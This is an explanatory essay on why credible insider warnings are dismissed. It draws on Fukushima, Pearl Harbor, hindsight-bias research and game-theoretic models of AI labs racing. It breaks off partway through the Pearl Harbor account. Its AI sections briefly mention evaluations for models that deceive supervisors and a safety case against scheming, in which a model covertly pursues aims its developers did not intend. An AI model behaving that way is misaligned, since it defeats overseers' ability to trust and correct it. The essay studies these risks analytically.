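# Why credible insider warnings about emerging risks get dismissed, and what this means for AI

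## What an insider warning is and where it can fail

An insider warning is a statement, by someone with privileged access or expertise, that serious harm is likely unless something changes. Historians, psychologists and safety engineers have studied why organisations act on some of these warnings and dismiss others since at least the 1960s, mostly in cases of military surprise and industrial accidents. The question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI) too, because people building the most capable systems have warned about them.

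Two nuclear plants on the same Japanese coast show both treatments. When the utility Tohoku Electric planned its first reactor at Onagawa, old records pointed to tsunamis of about 3 metres. A committee of nine experts began meeting in 1968 and argued that an earthquake further south, like those of 869 and 1611, could cause a higher tsunami. They advised raising the ground and judged that about 15 metres would be high enough. The company built the plant at 14.8 metres, as two of its managers, Sasagawa and Hirata, recount in *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* (2012).

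Four of the six reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. In March 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there. A team of employees took the figure to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, and began studying how to get a permit for a seawall. In July Muto told them that the company would not adopt the estimate, according to a team member's court testimony in The Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO worker*. On 11 March 2011 waves of about 13 metres hit both Daiichi and the Onagawa nuclear plant. Onagawa shut down safely. At Daiichi the water rose to 15.5 metres and knocked out most of the power, and three reactors melted down, according to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014).

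The two companies' situations were not fully comparable. Tohoku Electric could choose the height of its site before building, while TEPCO would have had to alter a running plant. Tohoku Electric had also favoured a height of around 15 metres before it convened the committee, so the experts only had to confirm its plan.

### Warnings and their neighbours

The 15.7-metre figure was at first only a forecast of how high the water might come if a certain earthquake occurred. It became a warning when the team took it to someone with power over the plant and argued that the plant's defences should reflect it. A complaint seeks redress for harm already done, often to the speaker. A leak is an unauthorised release of information to outsiders. It may contain no warning, and many insider warnings stay inside the organisation.

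Researchers use "voice" to mean speaking up at work about a problem, usually to someone with the power to fix it. The TEPCO team's report to Muto was an example. Dissent is open disagreement with a decision or a prevailing view, and some organisations have a dissent channel, a formal route for disagreement that bypasses the ordinary chain of command. Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation. It includes a confidential report to a regulator, though the word tends to suggest a public scandal. People who do any of these can face retaliation, which is punishment for having warned.

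Warnings also differ in how specific they are. Strategic warning is notice that a kind of threat is growing, without an exact time or place. Tactical warning is notice of a particular event, with its time, place or means. The 2008 estimate was strategic because it concerned a wave that might come next year or in several centuries. The earthquake gave tactical warning about 41 minutes before the first wave reached Daiichi, which was too late to build a wall. Strategic warning generally comes early enough for expensive precautions but gives the listener little reason to take them this year.

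### The warning chain

Between a danger and a precaution lie several steps, and a warning can fail at any of them.

| Link | What failure looks like | What might repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Nobody sees the danger, or nobody is looking | Monitoring, testing, attention to outside research |
| Voiced | Someone sees it and keeps quiet, from fear or a sense of futility | Protection from retaliation; managers who ask |
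| Passed on | A superior holds the message back or softens it | A dissent channel around that superior |
| Believed | The decision-maker hears the warning and judges it wrong | Independent review of the evidence, with a deadline |
| Ranked | The decision-maker accepts it and puts other concerns first | Limits agreed in advance; an official whose only job is safety |
| Acted upon | Everyone agrees and nobody acts, or the action is too small | A named owner, a budget and a date |

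The remedies cannot replace one another. A hotline can get a warning to executives but does not make them believe it, and more open-minded executives cannot act on a warning they never receive.

The failure at Fukushima involved more than one link, including noticing the risk. Japan's official hazard map divided the north-east into separate seismic zones and left out ruptures that crossed their boundaries. As a result, the expected earthquake had a magnitude of only about 7.7, while the actual one reached 9.0. Papers in 2007 and 2008 had suggested that magnitude 9 was possible at any subduction zone (a boundary where one tectonic plate slides under another). According to the National Research Council, Japan's disaster planners do not appear to have considered these papers.

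Inside TEPCO, though, people noticed the risk, spoke up and reached the right executive, Muto. His response can be read in two ways. A staff member testified that Muto switched from preparing a seawall to asking whether the assessment behind the tsunami estimate was correct, according to The Mainichi's *TEPCO staffer testifies execs put off tsunami measures at Fukushima plant* (2018). Muto told the court that re-examining the estimate was "an appropriate procedure" because its underlying data had low credibility, and denied trying to buy time, The Japan Times (2018) reported. On that account, the warning failed because Muto doubted the estimate. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission instead accused the company of "delaying tactics", as quoted in *Onagawa* (2014), Ryu and Meshkati's comparison of the Onagawa and Fukushima plants. If the commission was right, better evidence would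 not have helped, because doubt about the evidence was not the real obstacle.

TEPCO may also have been slow to act on tsunamis partly because it gave earthquakes priority. After a 2007 earthquake disrupted another of its stations, it installed a fire suppression system and an earthquake-resistant emergency centre to protect Daiichi against earthquakes, while asking for more studies of tsunamis. The National Research Council found the lack of urgency about tsunamis "puzzling" because the company did respond to new information about hazards, and had twice raised pumps at Daiichi after smaller revisions to its tsunami estimates.

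The last link can fail even when nobody disputes the warning. Richard Clarke, a former US counter-terrorism official who wrote a book on ignored experts, gave the example of the credit-reporting firm Equifax in a talk that MIT News covered in *Why we should welcome warnings*. Clarke said a data scientist repeatedly told the firm that hackers could get in, but responsibility for acting was spread across several people, a problem he called "diffusion of accountability".

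### What makes a warning credible

A warning is credible if it deserved serious weight given what people could know at the time, whatever happened later. It is more credible when the speaker has access to the relevant facts, has expertise in the relevant field, relies on evidence that others can test, and welcomes attempts to refute it. Clarke's similar criteria describe a recognised expert who works from data, gives that data to other specialists, and asks them to prove the conclusion wrong.

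A warning that meets these criteria is worth examining but may still be false. Clarke reports that the experts in question often said that nobody could refute them, but a claim about a rare future event is hard for anyone to refute. Clarke also describes "first occurrence syndrome", the tendency to discount anything that has never happened in the memory of the people involved. An outsider will find it difficult to distinguish a listener who is making this mistake from one who is reasonably asking why the event has never happened.

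The 2008 estimate does fairly well on this test. The team had access and relevant expertise, and worked from a 2002 assessment by a government earthquake research body. Other engineers could repeat the calculation. TEPCO's reasons for holding back, which its staff later gave to the National Research Council, also had some substance. There was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, neither the civil engineers' society nor other government agencies assumed a large tsunami source there, and nobody had established the source of the 869 tsunami.

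Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the disaster could have been foreseen or prevented. In June 2022 the Supreme Court called it unforeseeable but accepted that the experts' tsunami predictions were credible. A month later another court held that better safety measures could have prevented it and ordered former executives to pay more than 13 trillion yen, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023). In March 2025 the Supreme Court made the criminal acquittal of Muto and a colleague final, ruling that the 2002 assessment was not considered reliable enough to predict such a tsunami, Newsday (2025) reported. The Tokyo High Court reversed the 13 trillion yen order in June 2025, according to the anti-nuclear group CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*.

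Judges were deciding liability, which is a stricter test than whether an estimate deserved serious weight. Evidence too weak to convict anyone for ignoring it can still justify moving a generator uphill. The National Research Council lists several such measures short of a new seawall, such as sealing doorways against water and putting spare equipment on higher ground. It says these might not have been enough, but they might have reduced the damage and given the operators more time.

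### Hindsight

A listener can heed or dismiss a warning, and the danger can be real or not, which gives four outcomes. Warnings of a real danger were heeded at Onagawa and dismissed at Daiichi. When people heed a warning of an unreal danger, they take a precaution they did not need. When they dismiss one, nothing happens and hardly anyone remembers it. A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have occurred even without preventive action. The words "even without preventive action" matter because a successful precaution can remove the evidence that it was needed. Onagawa is unusual because a backup tide gauge, installed only a year earlier, recorded the wave that the high ground kept out.

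People who judge these outcomes afterwards know what happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how that knowledge affects judgement in three experiments, published as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read short accounts of real but obscure events, such as the war of 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. One group was not told the outcome. Four other groups were each told that one of the outcomes had occurred, and for three of those groups this was false.

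Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. They gave a Gurkha victory, which did not happen, a probability of 21.3%, compared with 38.4% among students told that it had. In all 24 such comparisons, across four events, students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also affected which facts students considered relevant. On a seven-point scale, they rated the relevance of a sentence saying that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 4.28 when they did not know the result, and at 5.78 when they thought the British had won. A memo in an accident file can likewise seem more important to readers who know about the accident.

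Trying to disregard the outcome barely helped. In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, but being told an outcome still raised the likelihood they gave it by 9.2 points. The third experiment is closest to judging a past decision-maker. Students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and overestimated what those students would have foreseen by 8.7 points.

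The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues (2021), tested 890 people and found an average shift of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and only 0.12 standard deviations when all comparisons were pooled. Other kinds of study provide stronger evidence that the bias is real. A review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports it in many experimental and real-world settings, including legal judgements and medical diagnosis. The review also found that telling people about the bias has no discernible effect on it, but helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might.

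Reconstructing the Fukushima warning means considering the 15.7-metre estimate alongside TEPCO's other estimates for Daiichi between 2002 and 2009, which ranged from 4.7 to 9.2 metres. The calculation behind the 15.7-metre figure was also a little less accurate than its near match with the eventual 15.5 metres suggests. Both figures describe how high the water climbed on the site, but the same calculation put the wave itself at no more than 10.2 metres, and the real one was about 13. Fischhoff writes in *Judgment and Decision Making* that he took the problem of reconstruction partly from a history of Pearl Harbor, where the true signals were buried among misleading ones.

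### Studying only disasters

Even if the files are read fairly, there is a second problem with how the cases are selected. Inquiries start from a catastrophe and work back to whoever foresaw it, so a collection of their cases contains only correct warnings that were wrongly dismissed. It leaves out false alarms and warnings that led to a quiet repair. Readers therefore cannot tell from it how often such warnings come true, or what distinguishes them from warnings that deserved dismissal, where a junior speaker, thin data and an impatient manager may be just as common.

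Ryu and Meshkati take a better approach by comparing a disaster with a near neighbour. They conclude that the root cause at Daiichi was TEPCO's safety culture, the priority that a company's leaders and staff give to safety over competing goals. But TEPCO also ran Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres to the south. It flooded too, and its operators shut down all four reactors safely with the help of one surviving outside power line. Daini was a near miss, an event that could have been a disaster but was averted by luck or a narrow margin. Since TEPCO ran both plants and only Daiichi had a meltdown, safety culture cannot be the whole explanation.

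Success stories have their own distortions. In one popular account, *‘Sense of duty’ prevented another Fukushima nuclear disaster*, a single executive, Yanosuke Hirai, insisted on a height of 14.8 metres at Onagawa while colleagues thought 12 was enough. Sasagawa and Hirata describe a committee and do not mention Hirai. Both versions may be partly true, but the first was told after the tsunami and centres on one hero.

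### The AI setting

Most insider warnings about AI come from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model is the trained program that answers questions, writes software or carries out tasks. Alignment is the work of making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. Safety evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it deceives the people supervising it.

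Labs use new models internally before they release them, and may never release some at all. Only a lab's staff and the outside testers it admits can observe an unreleased model. Some of those testers work for government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They count as insiders too, because they see things the public cannot.

This arrangement makes credibility harder to test. Outsiders can usually check where a person worked and what they know about the field. The evidence is harder to check when it consists of a model nobody else can run, and an employee who wants others to test it may first have to break a confidentiality agreement.

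## When a reasonable listener discounts a true warning

People who receive a warning rarely see the danger themselves. They have to judge from someone else's account how likely the danger is to be real and whether it justifies precautions. A listener can judge both well and still reject a warning that turns out to be correct.

### What one warning is worth

Suppose an executive reviews 1,000 projects, of which 20 are dangerous. The base rate, or how often the feared event occurs in comparable situations before considering any warning, is 2%. An engineer examines every project and warns about 80% of the dangerous ones and, by honest mistake, 10% of the harmless ones. The executive will hear 16 true warnings and 98 false ones, so only about 14% of the warnings are true.

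Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for a single project:

P(danger | warning) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 0.14

The calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before the warning, the odds of danger are 1 to 49. A warning is eight times as likely from a dangerous project as from a harmless one (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by eight, to 8 to 49. The probability of danger rises sevenfold, from 2% to about 14%, but is still low because it started very low.

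If a second engineer with the same record examines the project independently and also warns, the odds rise by another factor of eight and become 64 to 49, a probability of 57%. Independence here means that the two engineers do not tend to make the same mistakes about the same projects. If the second engineer has only read the first one's memo and repeated it, the probability stays at 14%. When ten people sign an open letter, a listener often cannot tell whether each of them examined the evidence or all of them relied on one person's examination.

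A source's motive matters for the same reason. A source who gains from alarm, perhaps through a bigger budget, might warn about 80% of dangerous projects and 60% of harmless ones. A warning from this source would multiply the odds of danger by only 1.33 and leave the probability at 2.6%. Even if the source is telling the truth this time, the listener has no way to know.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing" (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). A commercial motive is a fair reason to discount a company's general statements about danger, but a weaker reason to discount its report of a particular software flaw, because the software's maintainers can check that for themselves.

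### When 14% is enough

Whether 14% justifies a precaution depends on what the precaution costs. Richardson derives the usual rule for people who use weather forecasts in *Predictability and economic value*. A precaution costs C whether or not the bad event happens. Without it, the event causes a loss L with probability p, so the average loss is p × L. If the precaution prevents the whole loss, as the rule assumes, acting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, that is, when p is greater than the action threshold, C/L.

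If a disaster would cost the executive's company $100 million, a $5 million precaution has a threshold of 5% and a $20 million precaution has a threshold of 20%.

| What the executive hears | Probability of danger | Threshold 5% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 14% | Act | Do not act |
| Two independent warnings | 57% | Act | Act |
| Two warnings, one copied from the other | 14% | Act | Do not act |
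| One warning from a source with a motive | 2.6% | Do not act | Do not act |

At the higher threshold, acting on all 114 of the engineer's warnings would cost $2,280 million and prevent losses of $1,600 million. An executive with no other information would do better to dismiss them all, including the 16 that are true. At the lower threshold, the same precautions would cost $570 million, well below the losses they would prevent, so dismissing the warnings would be a mistake.

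Measured thresholds in weather-sensitive trades tend to be low. Richardson lists 3% for drying raisins and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. Building a seawall or delaying a product may cost a much larger share of the loss it is meant to prevent, which would raise the threshold. The threshold is also higher if the precaution is unreliable. A $5 million measure that prevents only a third of the expected loss has a threshold of 15%, just above the probability that one warning provides.

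The threshold for taking a precaution also depends on who would bear the loss. If the company would pay for only a quarter of the damage and its neighbours would suffer the rest, a precaution that is worth taking for society at a 5% probability of harm is worth taking for the company only at 20%. Between those two probabilities, the board could dismiss the warning without any error of reasoning and still make a bad decision for everyone else.

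Some disputes that seem to be about whether a warning is true are about how much harm acting on it would do. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September 2026 that the country could not pause AI development because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Someone who expects a pause to do that much harm would need to be almost certain of disaster before accepting a pause, so moderately better evidence of danger would not change their decision.

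### Misses and false alarms

The engineer also has a threshold for how strong the evidence must be before saying anything. Signal detection theory models this choice by treating the evidence about each project as a score. Dangerous projects usually score higher than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap, so any threshold will produce some misses (dangers the engineer doesn't warn about) and some false alarms. The essay *When should the fire alarm go off* compares this to a sprinkler system that should come on for a fire but not for dust. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Only better evidence, which separates the two ranges, can reduce both.

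If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the engineer's rates of 80% and 10% determine how far apart the curves are, and we can use that distance to calculate the rates at any other cut-off.

| Engineer's cut-off | Warnings about the 20 dangerous projects | Warnings about the 980 harmless projects | Probability of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 294 | 6% |
| Middle (the original example) | 16 | 98 | 14% |
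| High | 11 | 20 | 35% |

An executive with a threshold of 20% should act only on warnings from an engineer who uses the high cut-off. But this engineer says nothing about nine of the 20 dangerous projects. To give warnings that a demanding listener should heed, an insider has to stay silent about more real dangers.

Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the same reasoning to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They estimate that responding to an alarm costs the villagers $60, for six people losing an hour's work, and that a wolf attack costs $600, for three sheep. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms might then be false, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

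Roulston and Smith then assume that people respond less often when forecasters warn at lower probabilities. In their simplest version, precautions cost very little, and the proportion of people who respond equals the probability threshold for issuing a warning. The best threshold is then about 58%, whereas it would be close to zero if everyone always responded. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. But when high-probability forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces expected costs in the model by less than 5%, so the result is not a general argument for warning less.

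Their preferred solution is for forecasters to state a probability and let each listener apply their own threshold. Bolton and Katok (2018) note in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* that earlier studies found people made better decisions when given numerical risks than when given a single best guess. Listeners may still misjudge the forecaster afterwards. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist, although his estimate may have been exactly right.

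### Words and sacrifices

A listener who suspects a bias could correct for it by discounting what the source says a little, but the source can anticipate this and exaggerate more. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied this problem when the source can send any message without penalty and the listener cannot check it, which economists call cheap talk. They found that the better-informed source ends up reporting only a broad range that contains the truth.

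In the standard example, the severity of a danger can be anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants a level of precaution that matches the danger, and the warner always wants 0.1 more than that. The listener cannot trust precise reports, because the warner would inflate them. The warner can credibly convey at most whether the danger is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. The listener responds to each message with the average for its range, 0.15 or 0.65. At exactly 0.3, the warner wants a precaution of 0.4, halfway between the two responses, and so has no reason to prefer either message.

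A danger of 0.95 therefore gets a precaution of only 0.65. The warner is telling the truth and the listener believes it, but "high" covers a wide range of dangers, and the warner has no credible way to say that this case is worse than most. If the warner wants a precaution 0.25 or more above the listener's preferred level, even the two-message arrangement stops working and the listener learns nothing. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, people with identical interests can communicate everything, while people with directly opposed interests can communicate nothing useful.

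A listener has less reason to discount a warning when they can check the evidence for it. Economists have studied cases where people can withhold information but cannot lie about it, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places these at the opposite end of a continuum from cheap talk. A test result that others can reproduce is close to these cases, while an employee's general sense that a company is being reckless is close to cheap talk.

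A warner who cannot share the evidence may try to convince listeners by giving something up. Spence (1973) introduced the theory of costly signals in *Job Market Signaling*, which examined how employers could learn about a worker's ability from education. Education can be informative even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as it is harder for less able workers to obtain. In *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, each year of education costs the less productive group more than the other. Employers can tell the groups apart if some amount of education is worth its cost only to the more productive group. The signal works because the costs differ, so employers learn nothing from a signal that is equally expensive for everyone, even if it is very expensive.

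When an employee warns of a danger and resigns over it, forfeiting company shares, the resignation is good evidence that the employee believes the warning. Someone who expects the company to cause a disaster may think the shares are worth less and may find it painful to stay, while someone who exaggerates the danger to win a bigger budget would lose both the shares and the budget by leaving. The evidence is much weaker if a competitor has offered to replace the shares, if the employee was about to leave anyway, or if publicity will make up for the loss. Staying does not show insincerity, since an employee with debts or a work visa may believe the warning just as firmly.

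A sincere warning can also be wrong. In the running example, if a resignation rules out an ulterior motive, the listener can treat the employee as the honest engineer, who warns about 10% of harmless projects, rather than the source who warns about 60% of them. The probability of danger then rises from 2.6% to 14%, which is above a threshold of 5% but below one of 20%. It would rise further, perhaps to the 35% in the last table, if the employee would resign only on unusually strong evidence. If several colleagues resign over the same memo, they show that they all believe it, but the listener still has only one memo as evidence.

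### Prevention removes the evidence

The source's record may not settle these doubts, because acting on a warning changes the record. Suppose the executive takes precautions after all 114 of the engineer's warnings, and every precaution works. No disaster follows any of the warnings, and four disasters come from the 886 projects the engineer didn't warn about. Anyone who looked only at these outcomes would conclude that the warnings were worthless, even though acting on them had prevented 16 of the 20 disasters that would otherwise have happened.

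Partly effective precautions also distort the record, though less. If they prevent half of the disasters, eight disasters follow the 114 warnings, and the engineer seems to be right 7% of the time when the true figure is 14%. Precautions are also only partly effective in Ding's worked example, where a dangerous AI capability carries a 10% chance of an accident and defensive work after a warning lowers it to 7%. An observer would see no accident in 93% of the cases where people heeded a warning and 90% of the cases where they did not, and would need a great many cases to notice the difference.

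The better evidence is about the danger itself, such as the tide-gauge record at Onagawa. Similarly, an engineer who replaces a suspect part can cut it open and look for the crack. Without such evidence, explaining what happened may at least keep people from dismissing the next warning. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) advises that the public's response usually does not decline after a single false alarm if people understand why it happened.

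### Two AI labs that warn each other

The executive and the engineer are at least on the same side. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, considers two competing labs. Each has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its warning evidence to the other. The labs have reason to distrust each other, because a lab could exaggerate a risk to make its rival slow down.

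The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap." Hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay in an old state after conditions have changed. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a risk threshold for acting. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action.

The running example shows how this can happen. Each lab would lose 100 in a disaster, and its own safety project, which costs 5, would prevent that loss. A lab that pauses for the project while the other doesn't also loses 15 in market position. Acting alone is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of disaster is above 20%, while acting together is worthwhile above 5%. If both labs put the probability at 14%, both would gain by acting together, but neither will go first, even if they agree entirely about the evidence.

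The second result is that a lab can undermine trust in all shared evidence by sharing only the evidence that makes a warning look more severe. Suppose a lab runs nine independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 61%. If the lab publishes only its most alarming result, a rival who knows the lab ran nine tests should put the probability of danger at about 3%. If the lab had run only one test, the same result would raise that probability to 14%. Publishing all nine results would be far more informative, because a dangerous model would fail about seven of the tests and a harmless model about one.

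The ICML paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. A warning is therefore less credible in the case that matters most, when one lab is far ahead and is the only one that has seen the danger. The paper also examines whether labs could manipulate current early warning systems to their advantage. It offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, which draws on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

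Verification would not solve everything, because a rival may believe a warning and speed up in response. In Ding's model, a public warning proves that the hazard is real, but it is also evidence that the lab is ahead, because advanced labs find such hazards more often. Advanced labs have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In one worked case, 18% of advanced labs that find a hazard report it, compared with 28% of other labs, and a public warning leads the rival to speed up 61% of the time. When Ding adds a confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem, that last figure falls to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but they suggest that who hears a warning can matter as much as whether they believe it.

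Other work on races is consistent with this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a limited disaster would do little to slow a winner-takes-all race, because it would change competitors' beliefs but not their incentives. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' unsafe choices depended on their rival's moves and on who was ahead. Their measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict those choices. The finding supports the ICML paper's premise that fear of losing position drives the delay, though lab executives may behave differently from players of a simplified game.

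The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a model in which rival firms with little trust in one another always race to disaster, while those with moderate trust may stop at once or race on. At moderate trust, making it easier to see whether a rival has stopped can at first make matters worse, because each firm then prefers to wait for the other to stop. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

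### When nobody knows the base rate

The executive's calculations all started from an undisputed base rate of 2%. Engineers can count how often a type of engine has failed, but nobody has a comparable record for a new kind of AI system. Three listeners might agree that the engineer's warning multiplies the odds of danger by eight, but start from base rates of 0.2%, 2% and 10%. After the warning, they would put the probability of danger at 1.6%, 14% and 47%. Two of them would act if the threshold were 5%, but only one would if it were 20%. They might well argue about the engineer's reliability, even though they agree on it and differ only on the base rate.

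A reasonable listener can't start by giving the danger a probability of exactly zero, because under Bayes' rule no number of warnings could then raise it. Clarke's "first occurrence syndrome" has this effect in its most extreme form.

The engineer's rates of 80% and 10% are just as hard to establish for a person who gives one serious warning in a career. The cost-loss rule also has a limitation, which Richardson acknowledges. It assumes a user who cares only about average expense over many decisions. A company that a single disaster would destroy can't count on averaging its losses over many decisions, so it has reason to set a lower threshold for acting.

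The rule also offers only two choices, to act or to accept the risk, but most listeners could pay for more information first. For the executive who has heard one warning and faces a $20 million precaution, doing nothing carries an expected loss of $14 million. If the executive instead asks a second, independent engineer to examine the project, and takes the precaution only if that engineer also warns, the expected cost falls to about $6.8 million. The second opinion is therefore worth up to about $7 million, provided it arrives in time to act on. Expected costs don't justify refusing both the precaution and a cheap check. By this standard, Sakae Muto's decision to have TEPCO's tsunami estimate re-examined was defensible if the answer could have changed what the company did and if somebody had set a deadline for it.

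## Pearl Harbor and later surprise attacks

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at its base in Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and killed about 2,400 Americans. A joint committee of Congress conducted the last of eight official investigations and heard 43 witnesses over 70 days, according to the U.S. Senate. The committee published secret messages, letters and testimony, so historians can trace a piece of information from the person who first had it to the point where it was no longer passed on.

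### The danger on paper

In 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt kept the US Fleet in Hawaii after its spring exercises instead of letting it return to California, hoping its presence would deter Japan. Admiral James Richardson, who commanded the fleet, objected in letters and in person. Roosevelt heard the objection but ranked it below his diplomatic aim, and he replaced Richardson early in 1941. The case Richardson described to the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) was mostly that Hawaii lacked the supplies and facilities to prepare a fleet for war, and that Japan's leaders would know this and not be deterred. Popular accounts nevertheless often list him among the people who foresaw the attack.

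On 27 January 1941 the US ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, sent the first report to name Pearl Harbor as the target. He cabled that his Peruvian colleague had heard of a Japanese plan for a surprise mass attack there if trouble came with the United States. The Peruvian thought the plan "fantastic" but had heard of it from several sources. Naval intelligence forwarded the report to Richardson's successor, Admiral Husband Kimmel, commenting that it placed "no credence" in the rumours.

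That judgement was wrong but hard to fault. Admiral Yamamoto had written the idea down only weeks earlier and very few officers knew of it, so the rumour was probably gossip that happened to match the plan. The Peruvian's several sources may not have been independent of each other.

Senior officers could imagine the attack without the rumour. In the same month Rear Admiral Richmond Turner, the Navy's chief war planner, drafted a letter for the Navy Secretary describing a surprise attack on the fleet or its base as "easily possible" (quoted in E-International Relations). On 31 March the two officers responsible for air defence in Hawaii, Major General Frederick Martin and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, wrote that an air attack was the most likely and dangerous form of attack on Oahu. They expected it to come from carriers within about 300 miles, perhaps at dawn, and to have a good chance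 of complete surprise. The Japanese launched from a little over 200 miles away, just after dawn.

Martin and Bellinger also named the precaution, a daily air search in every direction. They added that Hawaii had enough aircraft and crews to sustain it only very briefly, so it was impractical unless other intelligence showed that a raid was probable within narrow time limits. In effect, they gave a strategic warning and explained that nobody could fully act on it without a tactical one.

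The Army Pearl Harbor Board concluded in *Critical Period* that the responsible authorities in Washington and Hawaii had "all expected an air attack" before it happened, but generally testified afterwards that they had not. The contradiction is smaller than the Board suggested, because an officer can plan for a possible raid and still be astonished when one comes on a particular day.

### What Washington knew and Hawaii didn't

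*Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack* records that by 1941 American codebreakers could read Japan's most important diplomatic messages, which Tokyo sent in a cipher the Americans called "purple". Only a handful of officials saw the translations, because the United States might have lost the source if wider circulation had alerted Japan. Kimmel and the Army commander in Hawaii, Lieutenant General Walter Short, did not see them regularly.

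On 24 September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. The US Army had decoded and translated the message by 9 October. Later writers called it the "bomb plot" message, and the Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946) discusses it as a "berthing" plan. Some readers in Washington noticed the unusual interest in one harbour. Others thought the grid was meant to shorten cables, or that the request was routine naval intelligence gathering, since Tokyo was also asking its consulates about ships in other ports, though in less detail.

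Washington never told Kimmel or Short about it. The Pentagon's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) judged that such material might have given them a greater sense of urgency and led them to see Hawaii as a likely target. On 6 December the consulate sent Tokyo a more explicit message, saying that there was still a good opportunity for a surprise attack. An American station intercepted it, but nobody translated it until the 8th, the day after the attack.

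On 27 November, with negotiations failing, the Navy Department sent Kimmel a dispatch labelled in its opening as "a war warning". The department told him to expect "an aggressive move by Japan" within days and named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula (in what is now southern Thailand) and Borneo as possible landing targets. It ordered "an appropriate defensive deployment" and did not mention Hawaii.

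*The War Warning of November 27th*, from the Navy's later Hewitt Inquiry, collects the drafters' explanations. Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, had named the places where his best intelligence suggested Japan would attack, and he and his advisers generally did not expect a raid on Hawaii. Turner, who drafted the dispatch, testified that he did expect some kind of attack there. He left Hawaii out because he was listing places Japan might invade, but a reader in Honolulu could not have known that.

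Turner had assumed that Kimmel would send out scouts, put the carriers to sea and bring ships and shore defences to high readiness. The Navy Department did not spell any of this out, because its policy was to give commanders broad discretion, and Stark did not ask Kimmel to report what he had done. Kimmel sent aircraft to the islands of Midway and Wake but otherwise left his deployment much as it was. One of his admirals, William Pye, told investigators that the fleet could not have prepared better for a war with no definite starting date.

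The Army sent Short a similar warning the same day. He thought the main threat was sabotage, had his aircraft parked close together where sentries could guard them, and cabled Washington that he had done so. Nobody in Washington told him he had misunderstood. According to the *Dorn Report*, the commanders in Hawaii were relying on Washington for timely tactical warning, while Washington assumed its message had put them on guard.

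### The last hours

The historian Richard Frank writes in *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference* that histories usually underplay the warnings on the morning of the attack. At 6:45 the destroyer *Ward* sank a small submarine near the harbour entrance and soon reported it. The report took most of an hour to pass up through the local command. Kimmel later explained that he was waiting for confirmation because the fleet had already had many false submarine contacts.

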